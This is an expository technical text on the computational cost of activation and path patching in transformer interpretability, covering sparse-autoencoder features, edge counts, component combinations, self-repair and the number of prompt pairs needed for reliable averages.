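Patching every feature at a position together would still not reproduce the clean activation, because the error term ε would keep its corrupted value. Since ε may contain some of the information about the changed name, Marks and colleagues treat it as a separate site. With one dictionary per layer, this adds 80 × 15 = 1,200 sites in the 70B model, or 400 at the five positions of the running example that can have an effect.

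The reconstruction error is too large to ignore. In Pythia-70M, the smallest model they studied, Marks and colleagues found that it accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. When they dropped the error by replacing activations with their reconstructions, the model's next-token loss rose by 0.24 to 0.58 for the residual stream, depending on the layer, but by only 0.01 to 0.05 for attention outputs. Dropping the errors from a sweep would save few runs and would noticeably change the model being measured.

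Patching the error shows how much of an effect the dictionary misses at that position, but not what the missing part represents, because the error is an unlabeled vector of 8,192 numbers in the 70B model. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* reports that error terms often carry a non-trivial share of the causal influence, especially on complex or unusual prompts.

### Dictionary count and active count

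The dictionary count is the number of features that exist:

layers × features per layer × positions

The active count includes only features that are nonzero in the clean run, the corrupted run or both. Skipping a feature that is zero in both loses no information, because patching it would replace a zero with a zero. The two baseline runs already show which features are active, so identifying them takes no extra forward passes.

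Suppose each layer of the 70B model has one dictionary of 65,536 features, eight times the width of the residual stream, and 100 of them are active at each position in each run. Counting every feature in the dictionaries gives 80 × 65,536 × 15 = 78.6 million sites for the 15-token prompt, twice the 39.3 million neuron sites. At most 200 features per layer and position are active in at least one of the two runs, so counting only those gives at most 80 × 200 × 15 = 240,000 sites.

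The five positions that matter in the running example have at most 80 × 200 × 5 = 80,000 active features. With the 400 error terms and two baseline passes, a complete sweep takes at most 80,402 passes, slightly more than patching every head output at all 15 positions. If the same 100 features are active in both runs at each position and only their values differ, the feature count falls to 40,000.

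### Published dictionaries

Gemma Scope, built for Google's Gemma 2 models, is the largest open collection of sparse autoencoders described in detail. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 autoencoders for it, with over 30 million features in total. They placed three in each layer of the 2B and 9B models, one each for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Marks and colleagues used the same three places in Pythia-70M, plus one dictionary for the token embeddings.

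| Model | Dictionaries | Features in each | Features per position | Features at 5 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 19 | 32,768 | 622,592 | 3,112,960 |
| Gemma 2 2B, narrow | 78 | 16,384 | 1,277,952 | 6,389,760 |
| Gemma 2 2B, wide | 78 | 65,536 | 5,111,808 | 25,559,040 |
| Gemma 2 9B, narrow | 126 | 16,384 | 2,064,384 | 10,321,920 |
| Gemma 2 9B, wide | 126 | 131,072 | 16,515,072 | 82,575,360 |
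| Gemma 2 27B | 3 | 131,072 | 393,216 | 1,966,080 |
| 70B model (hypothetical) | 80 | 65,536 | 5,242,880 | 26,214,400 |

With the wide dictionaries, the 9B model has more features per position than the hypothetical 70B model. The model fixes the number of neurons, but researchers choose the number of features when they train a dictionary. For the residual stream at layer 12 of the 2B model, Gemma Scope has dictionaries of seven sizes, from 16,384 features to 1,048,576, a factor of 64. The number of active features need not grow with dictionary size, because Lieberum and colleagues controlled sparsity separately and released dictionaries at several sparsity levels for each place and size.

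Gemma Scope covers only 3 of the 27B model's 46 layers, so a sweep that uses it cannot include every layer of that model. A successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Lieberum and colleagues note that earlier work on more modern models, such as Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, mostly covered the residual stream at a single layer.

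Using a dictionary for only one layer makes the sweep much smaller. Under the same assumptions, one layer of the 70B model in the running example has at most 200 × 5 = 1,000 active features, plus five error terms. The sweep shows only which features matter at that layer.

### Measured sparsity

Kramár and colleagues estimate that sparsity makes the number of sites 20 to 50 times smaller than the number of neurons, based on early sparse autoencoders with 10 to 20 active features per position for 500 neurons. This estimate is for a single run. If the clean and corrupted runs activate entirely different features, a sweep over the pair has to cover 20 to 40 features per position, and the number of sites is only 12 to 25 times smaller than the number of neurons.

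The dictionaries for Pythia-70M allow a similar comparison. Marks and colleagues measured the average number of active features on ordinary text:

| Place | Dictionaries | Active features per position, all dictionaries together |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 1 | 3 |
| Attention outputs | 6 | 915 |
| MLP outputs | 6 | 524 |
| Residual stream | 6 | 422 |
| Total | 19 | 1,864 |

Pythia-70M has 12,288 neurons, about 23 times the number of active features per position in the MLP dictionaries. This ratio is within Kramár and colleagues' range. Across all 19 dictionaries the ratio is only 6.6, and it could fall to 3.3 for two runs with no active features in common. Part of the difference arises because the 19 dictionaries also cover attention outputs and the residual stream, which a neuron sweep does not test.

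The dictionaries average 98 active features each, close to the 100 assumed for the 70B model. But each activation has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M and 8,192 in the 70B model, so a hundred features may well describe the larger activations less accurately, leaving more in the error term. Kramár and colleagues call it an open question how sparse a very large model's dictionary can be and still reconstruct the activations tolerably well.

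A more cautious estimate applies their own ratio of 20 to 50 times fewer active features than neurons. If that held for the 70B model, the five positions would have 262,000 to 655,000 active features in one run, and up to 1.3 million across both. This is 3 to 16 times the 80,000 in the hypothetical case, but at least ten times fewer than the 13.1 million neuron sites at those positions.

### How Marks and colleagues handled the count

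Marks and colleagues looked for the features behind subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. After one of their prompts, "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb should be "does". The corrupted version has "athletes", so the verb should be "do". They treated each feature and each error at each position as a separate site.

Marks and colleagues write that exact patching of a very large number of components "cannot be done efficiently", so they estimate the effects from gradients. Their preferred method, integrated gradients, averages the gradients at ten points between a site's two values. It can handle all the features of one dictionary together, but two dictionaries need separate computations when one feeds into the other. The 19 dictionaries of Pythia-70M therefore need at most 190 gradient computations per prompt pair, however many features they contain.

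Exact patching would also have been feasible for a single pair on this small model. The two prompts differ from the second word onwards, which leaves five positions if each word is one token. At average sparsity, each position has at most 3,728 active features across the two runs, plus 19 errors, so a complete sweep takes at most about 18,700 patched runs. Repeating the sweep is the greater obstacle, because Marks and colleagues averaged effects over many examples and, in another experiment, extracted the relevant features for thousands of behaviours.

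They did run exact patches on 30 inputs to check the estimates, which took up to 560,000 runs if they patched every active feature and error. Attribution patching, the simpler gradient estimate, was generally accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were considerably more accurate there. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that the autoencoder's activation function could add further error to gradient estimates, but they did not measure how much.

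Later papers also describe exact patching of individual features as requiring a lot of compute. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* uses approximations for this reason. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) write that feature-level methods such as Marks and colleagues' reach "tens of thousands of components". This is about the number of active features for a short prompt. Counting every dictionary feature at the same five positions in Pythia-70M gives 3.1 million.

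Only a small fraction of the active features mattered much. About 100 sites accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on these tasks, and about 500 for most of Gemma 2 2B's. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of Pythia-70M's performance and about 50,000 for half of Gemma 2 2B's. The comparison covers only the later two thirds of each model, and it somewhat favours features because the selected sites include reconstruction errors, each of which is a vector rather than a single number.

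### Costs outside the pass count

Counting forward passes leaves out the computation needed to run the dictionaries. In the hypothetical case, each dictionary has 8,192 × 65,536 weights for computing the feature values and the same number for turning them back into an activation, for a total of 1.07 billion. The dictionaries for all 80 layers have 86 billion weights, more than the 70B model itself. Sending every activation through its dictionary would more than double the arithmetic in each run.

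An exact sweep can avoid nearly all of this by computing the feature values once for each baseline run and storing them. Each patched run then only adds the right multiple of vᵢ to one activation. The result is the same because everything before the patch is unchanged from the corrupted run, and the other features and the error keep their stored values.

Training the dictionaries takes much more computation, and Marks and colleagues call it the main bottleneck for applying their method to larger models. Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of its dictionaries on 8 billion tokens each and stored about 20 pebibytes (some 22 million gigabytes) of activations.

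For the 70B model, producing activations for 8 billion tokens would take roughly as much computation as 533 million forward passes on the 15-token prompt. This is more than 13 times the computation of the complete neuron sweep, and it excludes training the dictionaries. One run over the text can supply activations for all 80 layers, and the trained dictionaries can be reused in any number of later sweeps. A neuron sweep takes less computation for an experimenter who is studying one prompt and has no dictionaries, but a feature sweep takes far less if published dictionaries are available.

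### Where the saving shrinks or disappears

An experimenter can skip inactive features only when the patch value comes from the other prompt. Kramár and colleagues suggest also looking for features that would have a large effect if switched on. This search has to include features that are zero in both runs, which brings the count for the 70B model back to the full 78.6 million. It also has to include the first ten positions again, because the inserted values no longer match the ones already there. The stored runs contain no value to insert, so the experimenter has to choose one, and testing three strengths triples the number of runs.

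The active count rises in direct proportion to the dictionary's density. In the hypothetical case, it reaches the number of neurons, and the whole advantage is lost, only when 16,384 features are active per layer and position in each run, a quarter of the dictionary.

Patching all positions at once reduces the number of forward passes much less for features than for neurons. It makes a neuron sweep over 512 positions 512 times smaller, because the same neurons exist at every position. Features differ because different tokens activate different ones. In Pythia-70M, an average of 28% of each dictionary was active at least once in a batch of 512 tokens, or about 175,000 features. Patching each position separately would take about 954,000 forward passes at average sparsity, so patching all positions at once reduces the number by a factor of only 5.5.

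Using many prompts can also increase the number of features that need a run. Some experiments patch in an activation averaged over many prompts, as Todd and colleagues did with heads. This average is nonzero for any feature that was active on even one of the prompts, so the list of sites grows towards the full dictionary. If the experimenter sweeps each prompt pair separately, a feature that is inactive on both prompts still needs no run, because its effect on that pair is exactly zero and can be counted as zero in the average effect. Marks and colleagues set features to zero on a single prompt when they had no corrupted prompt, which limits the runs to features active on that prompt.

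The number of possible connections between features also grows much faster than the number of features. With 200 active features in each of two layers, there are 40,000 possible connections between them at a single position.

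## Connections and combinations of components

Patching a head's output changes what every later component reads from that head. The result shows how much the head matters, but not which later components pass on its information. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that look the same in such an experiment. In one, component A affects the output only through a later component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B also reads from A and boosts or cancels its signal.

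Path patching can tell these apart. It changes what one component sends to one later component and leaves its other connections alone. Such a connection is an edge. Suppose A is a head in layer 8 of GPT-2 small and B a head in layer 10, and the experimenter wants to know whether B's query at the final token depends on A. The residual stream that B reads is a sum, and A's output is one term in it. The experimenter replaces only that term, and only for B's query:

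patched input to B's query = corrupted input + (A's clean output − A's corrupted output)

B's key and value still use the corrupted input, and so do all other components that read from A. Everything after B then responds as usual.

### Runs per connection

The two baseline runs already contain both outputs of A, so computing the altered input takes one addition. Measuring the effect then takes one patched run per edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) also count one forward pass per edge in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. A sweep over E edges on one prompt pair therefore takes 2 + E passes.

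Wang and colleagues, who introduced path patching, used four passes for one measurement. The first two were the baselines. In the third, they gave A its value from the other prompt, held all other heads at their original values, and recorded B's resulting query. In the fourth, they ran the original prompt with the recorded query and measured the logit difference. They needed the third pass because they let the MLPs between A and B respond to the change. Their path from A to B therefore includes routes through MLPs, while an edge is only the direct route.

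Because all other heads are fixed, a single third run per sender gives the altered query, key and value of every later head. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and so 28,512 connections from a head to a later head's query, key or value. With 132 sending heads, measuring every connection takes 132 + 28,512 = 28,644 runs after the baselines, compared with 57,024 if the third run is repeated for every connection.

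Wang and colleagues measured far fewer connections than this. They started from the heads that write directly to the output, then looked for heads that affect those heads' queries, and continued backwards. Each step treated a group of heads as one receiver, so it took at most 288 runs per prompt pair, or 57,600 for 200 pairs, though they used more than 200. They found four heads in layers 7 and 8 this way, which direct the name-copying heads' attention away from the repeated name.

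A path can also consist of several edges. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) tests whether the attention output of layer 10 affects the model's output through the MLP in the same layer. That MLP can affect the output directly or through the MLP in layer 11, so the experiment patches both routes together.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method to any set of paths in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, and note that the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP steps, and information can go through or around each one, so there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, routes from input to output, even without dividing attention into heads. The 70B model has 2¹⁶⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, so sweeping all complete paths is impossible, and exhaustive sweeps of connections have to use single edges.

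### Counting the edges

The usual graph has one node for the input, one for each head, one for each MLP and one for the output. Each head has separate inputs for its query, key and value. Every node has an edge to each input of every later node.

In GPT-2 small, each layer adds 13 nodes (12 heads and an MLP). Each head in layer l can read from 1 + 13 × (l − 1) earlier nodes, which adds up to 870 over the 12 layers. Each layer has 36 head inputs, so 36 × 870 = 31,320 edges end at heads. An MLP also reads from the heads in its own layer, which gives it 13 × l sources, or 1,014 over the 12 layers. The output reads from all 157 nodes before it.

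| Edges ending at | GPT-2 small | 70B model, 64 keys and values per layer | 70B model, 8 keys and values per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 36 × 870 = 31,320 | 192 × 205,480 = 39,452,160 | 80 × 205,480 = 16,438,400 |
| MLPs | 1,014 | 210,600 | 210,600 |
| Output | 157 | 5,201 | 5,201 |
| Total | 32,491 | 39,667,961 | 16,654,201 |

The last column applies grouped-query attention to the 70B model. A layer then has 64 + 8 + 8 = 80 head inputs instead of 192, which removes 58% of the edges.

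A model with L layers and H heads per layer has roughly 1.5 × (L × H)² edges. The 70B model has 36 times as many heads as GPT-2 small and 1,221 times as many edges. Syed and colleagues write that the number of passes one edge-by-edge search algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes. But the number of edges grows only quadratically, as Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, so this is an overstatement if the algorithm tests each edge once.

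An edge sweep that patches all token positions together takes 32,493 passes on GPT-2 small, slightly fewer than a neuron sweep. On the 70B model it takes 39.7 million, about as many as patching every neuron separately at all 15 positions. Patching each edge separately at the five positions that matter in the running example takes about 162,000 passes on GPT-2 small and 198 million on the 70B model.

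Syed and colleagues did not patch every edge of GPT-2 small because they thought it would take too much compute. They average their scores over a set of prompt pairs, so the number of passes would be multiplied by the number of pairs. For a single pair, patching every edge would take about a quarter as many passes as Todd and colleagues used for one task on Llama 2 70B.

### Edge counts in published work

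*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) gives the same total of 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small. Only 464 of them appeared in any of the circuits it compares, where a circuit is a set of components or edges that accounts for a behaviour. Most runs in a complete edge sweep would probably test edges with little effect on the behaviour, although an edge left out of the circuits can still have some effect.

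Other papers define the graph differently. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) counts 2,041 edges in GPT-2 small, which is the total if all heads in a layer share one input (870 + 1,014 + 157). The same rule gives 43,993 edges for Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers of 32 heads. This is consistent with the paper's statement that Qwen3-4B has 22 times as many edges as GPT-2 small.

Bhaskar and colleagues report 3,872,820 edges for CodeLlama-13B, which has 40 layers of 40 heads. The calculation above gives 3,877,661. The difference of 4,841 equals the number of edges that leave the input, so they probably did not count those edges.

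*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports the largest totals because it counts edges separately at each token position. On prompts like the running example, it reports averages of 593,474 edges for GPT-2 small and 25.7 million for Llama 3 8B. These are about 18 and 16 times the totals without positions, or roughly one copy of the graph per token. The Llama figure appears to include separate key and value inputs for every head, although in the model four heads share each key and value. With shared inputs, the graph would have 805,681 edges without positions, and the prompts would need to be about twice as long to reach 25.7 million.

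These differences matter when papers describe a circuit by its number of edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a 262-edge circuit for comparing years, in a graph with separate query, key and value inputs. *Circuit Condensation* reports a 58-edge circuit for choosing the right name. The two circuits come from different graphs as well as different tasks. The first contains 0.8% of the 32,491 edges in its graph, and the second contains 2.8% of 2,041 edges.

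### Parts that matter only together

An edge sweep still patches one edge at a time, and some components have a visible effect only when patched together. The earlier example of a component C that reads from two others covered an AND case, where C needs both, and an OR case, where either one is enough. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues discuss another arrangement, in which a majority vote of several identical components determines the output. The table shows how patching one or two of the heads that feed C affects the behaviour.

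| Case | Noise one | Denoise one | Noise two | Denoise two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two heads | breaks | no effect | breaks | restored |
| OR of two heads | no effect | restored | breaks | restored |
| Majority of three heads | no effect | no effect | breaks | restored |

A noising sweep and a denoising sweep together find the heads in the AND and OR cases. In the majority case, both sweeps show zero effect for every head, even though the three heads together determine the answer. Finding them requires patching heads in pairs, or in sets of three when the majority is over five heads.

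Heimersheim and Nanda describe an invented but realistic AND case, in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean value already contains the results of the earlier steps.

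### Pairs and larger sets

GPT-2 small has 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs of heads, and the 70B model has 13,104,640. Sweeping all pairs in the 70B model, with all positions patched together, takes about as many runs as the neuron sweep over five positions of the running example. The experimenter also needs the single-head sweep to see whether a pair's joint effect differs from the sum of the two heads' separate effects.

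GPT-2 small has 487,344 sets of three heads, and the 70B model has 22.4 billion. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, subsets of any size. Testing them all at a billion runs per second would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years. For the 70B model, the number of subsets has 1,542 digits.

Researchers therefore have to choose which larger sets to test, and the choice can affect the conclusion. Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small was complete. If it is, disabling any subset of its heads should have about the same effect on the circuit alone as on the whole model. Even 26 heads have 67 million subsets, so they tested only a few. The gap between the circuit and the model was small for ten random sets and for several groups of heads with similar roles. But when they built sets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached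 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. Testing only the random and grouped sets would have suggested that the circuit was complete.

Single-head effects can still be a good guide to which heads to combine. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small continues a range of numbers such as "The organization estimates that 40-". They patched each of the 144 heads separately on 100 prompt pairs, which takes 14,400 patched runs, and then added heads to their explanation in order of individual effect. The first two heads accounted for 72.8% of the behaviour by their measure, and the first eight for 98.0%. As they point out, this shows that these heads are sufficient, but it could miss others that do the same job. In a majority vote, for example, any majority would score just as well as the full set of voters.

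### Self-repair

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are roughly a real example of the OR case. Wang and colleagues found eight of them by repeating path patching with the three name-copying heads disabled.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) looked for such compensation in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers. It used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. For each prompt, it replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at the final token with that layer's output on another prompt. It drew replacements from 15 prompts because single replacements gave noisy results. Using all 15 for each of the 64 attention and MLP layers takes 64 × 15 × 1,209 = 1,160,640 patched runs.

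They then measured how much the direct contributions of later layers to the top-scoring token changed in response. In the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the lost score, the result that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. Part of this compensation came from later attention layers, which acted as backups and contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the top-scoring token's score and did so less after the patch. At layer 23, the compensation explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response, and nearly all of it came from MLPs.

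For every layer after the thirteenth, later layers on average compensated only partly for a patch, so the patch usually still had a visible effect. But if a layer directly adds 1.0 to a score and later layers restore 0.7 when it is patched, a sweep measures an effect of only 0.3. It therefore ranks that layer below one that adds 0.5 and gets no compensation.

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from randomly switching off parts of the network during training. This model was trained without that technique, so it cannot be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident and so rewards robustness. They tested whole layers of one model on one kind of prompt, and the figures may differ for single heads or other tasks.

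### Reading a complete single-site sweep

A complete sweep gives the exact effect of overwriting each site alone, for one prompt pair and one patching direction, with all later components recomputed. A large effect is good evidence that the site carries relevant information. An effect near zero is harder to interpret because the site may be irrelevant, a backup component may have compensated for it, it may only work together with sites that still have the wrong value, or its effects along different paths may cancel.

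One more run can show whether the sweep missed something important. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend noising every component outside the proposed circuit at once and checking whether the behaviour persists. If the experimenter noises all the heads that had little effect together and the model still favours "Mary", those heads are jointly unnecessary on this prompt pair. If it doesn't, some of them matter in combination, and the experimenter has to search pairs and larger sets to find which ones.

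## Prompt pairs and repeated measurements

Repeating a complete sweep on the same prompt pair gives the same results, apart from rounding. Results vary between pairs because the effect of patching a site also depends on the names, their order and the rest of the wording.

The running example already contains such an influence. If only the identity of the giver mattered, the two logit differences that TransformerLens measured, +3.337 and −3.202, would be equal in size, but their midpoint is about 0.07 in favour of "Mary". The model may give a higher logit to the token "Mary" in general, perhaps because of how often it appeared in training, or to the second name in the sentence. This pair can't distinguish the two explanations because Mary is the second name in both prompts.

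A second prompt pair that begins "When Mary and John went to the store" can separate the preference for "Mary" from the preference based on name order. Its midpoint contains the same preference for "Mary" but the opposite order preference. If the two preferences add up, half the sum of the two pairs' midpoints gives the preference for "Mary", and half their difference gives the order preference. Testing other names then shows whether the result is specific to John and Mary.

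### What multiplies the count

Each prompt pair needs its own sweep. Patching the head outputs of the 70B model at the five positions that matter takes 25,600 runs for one pair and 2.56 million for 100. Doing both noising and denoising doubles the total for 100 pairs to 5.12 million.

Swapping the roles of the two prompts in a pair also doubles the count, unless both noising and denoising have already been run. Denoising after the swap uses the same runs as noising before the swap, with only the sign of the measure changed, so running both directions on both versions takes two sweeps rather than four. Reversing the order of the names, however, produces new prompts and needs new runs.

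Corrupting prompts with random noise adds another factor, the number of noise draws. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, here the Space Needle, instead of writing a corrupted prompt, and then denoised one site at a time. One draw of noise may damage the subject more than another, so they repeated this with ten draws for each of 1,000 facts.

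GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and this prompt has seven tokens, which makes 336 sites for the residual stream. Meng and colleagues also restored MLP outputs and attention outputs, in windows of about ten layers centred on each layer, for a total of 3 × 336 = 1,008 sites. The patched runs for one fact are

1,008 × 10 = 10,080

plus 11 baseline runs, one clean and ten noisy. If all 1,000 prompts had seven tokens, the whole study would take about 10.1 million passes. One fact with one draw of noise would take 1,010.

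### Pair counts in published studies

Kramár and colleagues built the pairs for their name task from six names. A clean prompt uses two of them, and the corrupted prompt replaces the giver with a third, so there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 pairs. Their 100 pairs for "a" and "an" match each of ten nouns that take "a" with each of ten that take "an". Because these combinations reuse prompts, the 100 noun pairs need only 20 baseline runs instead of 200, but the patched runs still have to cover every pair.

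To get exact reference effects, Zhang and colleagues planned to patch every neuron in three layers on 100 prompts for each of three tasks. They completed all 100 per task on Gemma 2 9B, but only 52 to 56 on Qwen3-14B and 10 to 40 on Qwen3-32B. The completed sweeps contain about 27.5 million patched runs. In a separate study of average effects over attention heads, they used 50 prompts per task to learn corrections and another 100 to evaluate them.

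| Study | Sites per prompt | Prompts or pairs | Repeats | Patched runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, number ranges | 144 | 100 | 1 | 14,400 |
| Lieberum and colleagues, after screening | 45 | 1,024 | 1 | 46,080 |
| Todd and colleagues, one task on Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 25 | 1 | 128,000 |
| McGrath and colleagues | 64 | 1,209 | 15 | 1.2 million |
| Kramár and colleagues, names on Pythia-12B | 28,800 | 120 | 1 | 3.5 million |
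| Zhang and colleagues, one task on Gemma 2 9B | 43,008 | 100 | 1 | 4.3 million |
| Meng and colleagues, seven-token prompts | 1,008 | 1,000 | 10 | 10.1 million |
| Vig and colleagues | 9,984 | 2,873 | 1 | 28.7 million |

The figures for Kramár and colleagues assume four sites per head, five positions and a complete sweep on every pair. Half of these studies used 25 to 120 prompts or pairs, and the others used at least 1,000. Whether 100 prompts or pairs are enough depends on how much the effects vary.

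### How much results vary between prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* used exact patching on every edge of GPT-2 small, on each input separately, for the name task and for comparing years. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. According to the paper, this method takes two forward passes per edge for each input, or 64,982 per input, which is about twice as many as a sweep with stored baselines.

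The same paper also searched for circuits, using gradient estimates instead of exact patches. It sampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 new datasets and searched for a circuit in each. Averaged over three models and three tasks, two circuits shared 56% of the edges that appeared in at least one of them. If the two circuits are the same size, this means they have about 72% of their edges in common. Only part of the difference comes from the prompts, because gradient estimates add their own errors and a small change can push an edge across the cut-off.

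Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 80%. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that wording had a much stronger influence. They estimated a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. The earlier paper compared circuits for whole datasets and did not reword the subject-verb prompts, so the results do not directly contradict each other. But Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template in the name and year tasks.

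The size of the site also matters. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used gradient-based methods to select the top 10% of units for each of 1,000 examples per task, on six tasks and five models. They then measured the share of each selection made up of units that were selected for at least half of the examples. The median share for attention heads and whole MLPs was 89% with one method and 78% with another, while for neurons it was about 4% with both.

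The figure for heads and MLPs is high partly because some components matter for almost any prompt. With one of the two methods, disabling another task's circuit reduced accuracy nearly as much as disabling the task's own circuit. Still, the gap suggests that an average over prompts describes a typical neuron much less accurately than it describes a typical head.

### How many pairs an average needs

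If the effect of a site has a standard deviation of s between pairs, the average over n pairs has a standard error of

s / √n

If the measured effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits across prompt pairs, a standard error of 0.05 logits requires (0.5 / 0.05)² = 100 pairs. Halving the standard error to 0.025 requires 400. For an edge whose standard deviation is half its mean effect, 100 pairs give a standard error of 5% of the mean, and 25 pairs give 10%.

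This assumes that the pairs are independent draws from all the prompts the experimenter wants to describe. The 120 name pairs are not independent, because they share six names. They give the exact average for those names, but less information about names in general than 120 unrelated pairs would.

Templates cause the same problem. Suppose the spread is 0.3 between templates and 0.4 between pairs within a template, for a total of 0.5 (0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5²). With 100 pairs from one template, the apparent standard error is 0.04, but the average has an error of about 0.30 as an estimate for all templates, because the one template may be unusual. Using ten templates with ten pairs each reduces this error to about 0.10, and using 100 templates with one pair each reduces it to 0.05. All three designs take the same number of patched runs.

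Repeated noise helps even less. If effects vary by s between facts and by r between draws of noise on the same fact, the standard error for n facts with k draws each is

√(s²/n + r²/(nk))

With both spreads at 0.5 and 1,000 facts, increasing the draws per fact from one to ten lowers the standard error from 0.022 to 0.017. Using the same number of runs to test 10,000 facts with one draw each would lower it to 0.007. Repeated draws are worthwhile when suitable facts are scarce or when the experimenter wants a reliable result for each fact.

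### More sites need more pairs

A standard error describes one site chosen in advance. A sweep tests many, and the experimenter looks at the largest averages. Some of these will be large by chance. Suppose S sites all have a true average effect of zero, and their effects vary between pairs independently, normally and with the same spread s. The largest of the S averages is then roughly

s × √(2 ln S / n)

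To keep this below a fixed threshold, n must grow in proportion to ln S. ln S is 4.97 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and 17.49 for the 39.3 million neuron sites of the 70B model, so the neuron sweep needs about 3.5 times as many pairs. The table uses a spread of 0.5 logits.

| Sites | Largest chance average over 100 pairs | Pairs needed to bring it down to 0.1 | Patched runs |
|---|---|---|---|
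| 144 (heads, GPT-2 small) | 0.16 | 249 | 36,000 |
| 5,120 (heads, 70B) | 0.21 | 428 | 2.2 million |
| 13.1 million (neurons at 5 positions, 70B) | 0.29 | 820 | 10.7 billion |
| 39.3 million (neurons at 15 positions, 70B) | 0.30 | 875 | 34.4 billion |

The last row applies only if the prompts already differ at the first position, because positions before the first difference cannot produce a large average by chance.

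The formula is approximate and gives a value somewhat too high for 144 sites. Using the expected maximum instead raises the ratio from 3.5 to about 4.5. For a 5% risk that any site exceeds the threshold, the ratio is about 3.

The other assumptions matter more. Neurons that respond together behave like fewer independent sites, which lowers the largest average effect that arises by chance, while occasional very large effects raise it. A single neuron usually has a smaller effect than a head, and so probably a smaller spread, but finding it requires a lower threshold. If the spread and the threshold shrink by the same factor, the number of pairs needed stays the same.

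To guard against chance, an experimenter can sweep all 39.3 million sites on fewer than 875 pairs, then retest the 1,000 sites with the largest averages on 875 new pairs. The retest adds only 875,000 runs. The new pairs played no part in the selection, so they give unbiased averages for the selected sites. A site with a real effect can still be missed if its average in the first sweep is too small.

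### Averages and separate results

Testing more pairs makes the average more precise, but the average may not be what the experimenter wants. Kramár and colleagues found a few sites that respond to only one name. In their set of 120 pairs, each name is the right answer in 20. A site with an effect of 0.6 on those 20 pairs and none on the others averages 0.1, the same as a site with an effect of 0.1 on every pair.

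Effects can also cancel. If a site raises the score by 0.4 on half of the pairs and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, its average is 0.05, although its typical effect is 0.35. Kramár and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio:

1 − |sum of the effects| / sum of their absolute values

The ratio is 0 if all effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. Here it is 1 − 0.05 / 0.35, or about 0.86. They report that effects often cancel across pairs in the name task, so they average absolute values when they estimate effects from gradients. This average keeps sites whose effects change sign between pairs, but it does not show the direction of the effect or whether it comes from many pairs or few.

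Keeping a separate result for each pair avoids the choice and takes no extra forward passes, because the sweep already measures every site on every pair. The experimenter only has to store the results, which take up about 16 gigabytes at 32-bit precision for 39.3 million sites and 100 pairs. When Zhang and colleagues test approximations, they also measure the error of the effects on each prompt separately from the error of the average effects.

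The number of pairs also affects the chance of seeing a rare effect at all. If a site matters on 1% of prompts, 100 random pairs have a 63% chance of showing its effect at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 pairs.

### Measuring the promising sites first

Finding the sites with the largest average effects doesn't require running every site on every pair. Kramár and colleagues describe a scheme that repeats two steps. It first patches each unfinished site on one pair not yet used for that site. It then ranks the unfinished sites by the average size of their effects so far and runs the top ones on all their remaining pairs. The number of sites completed in each round is the total number of sites divided by the number of pairs, so the two steps use similar numbers of runs.

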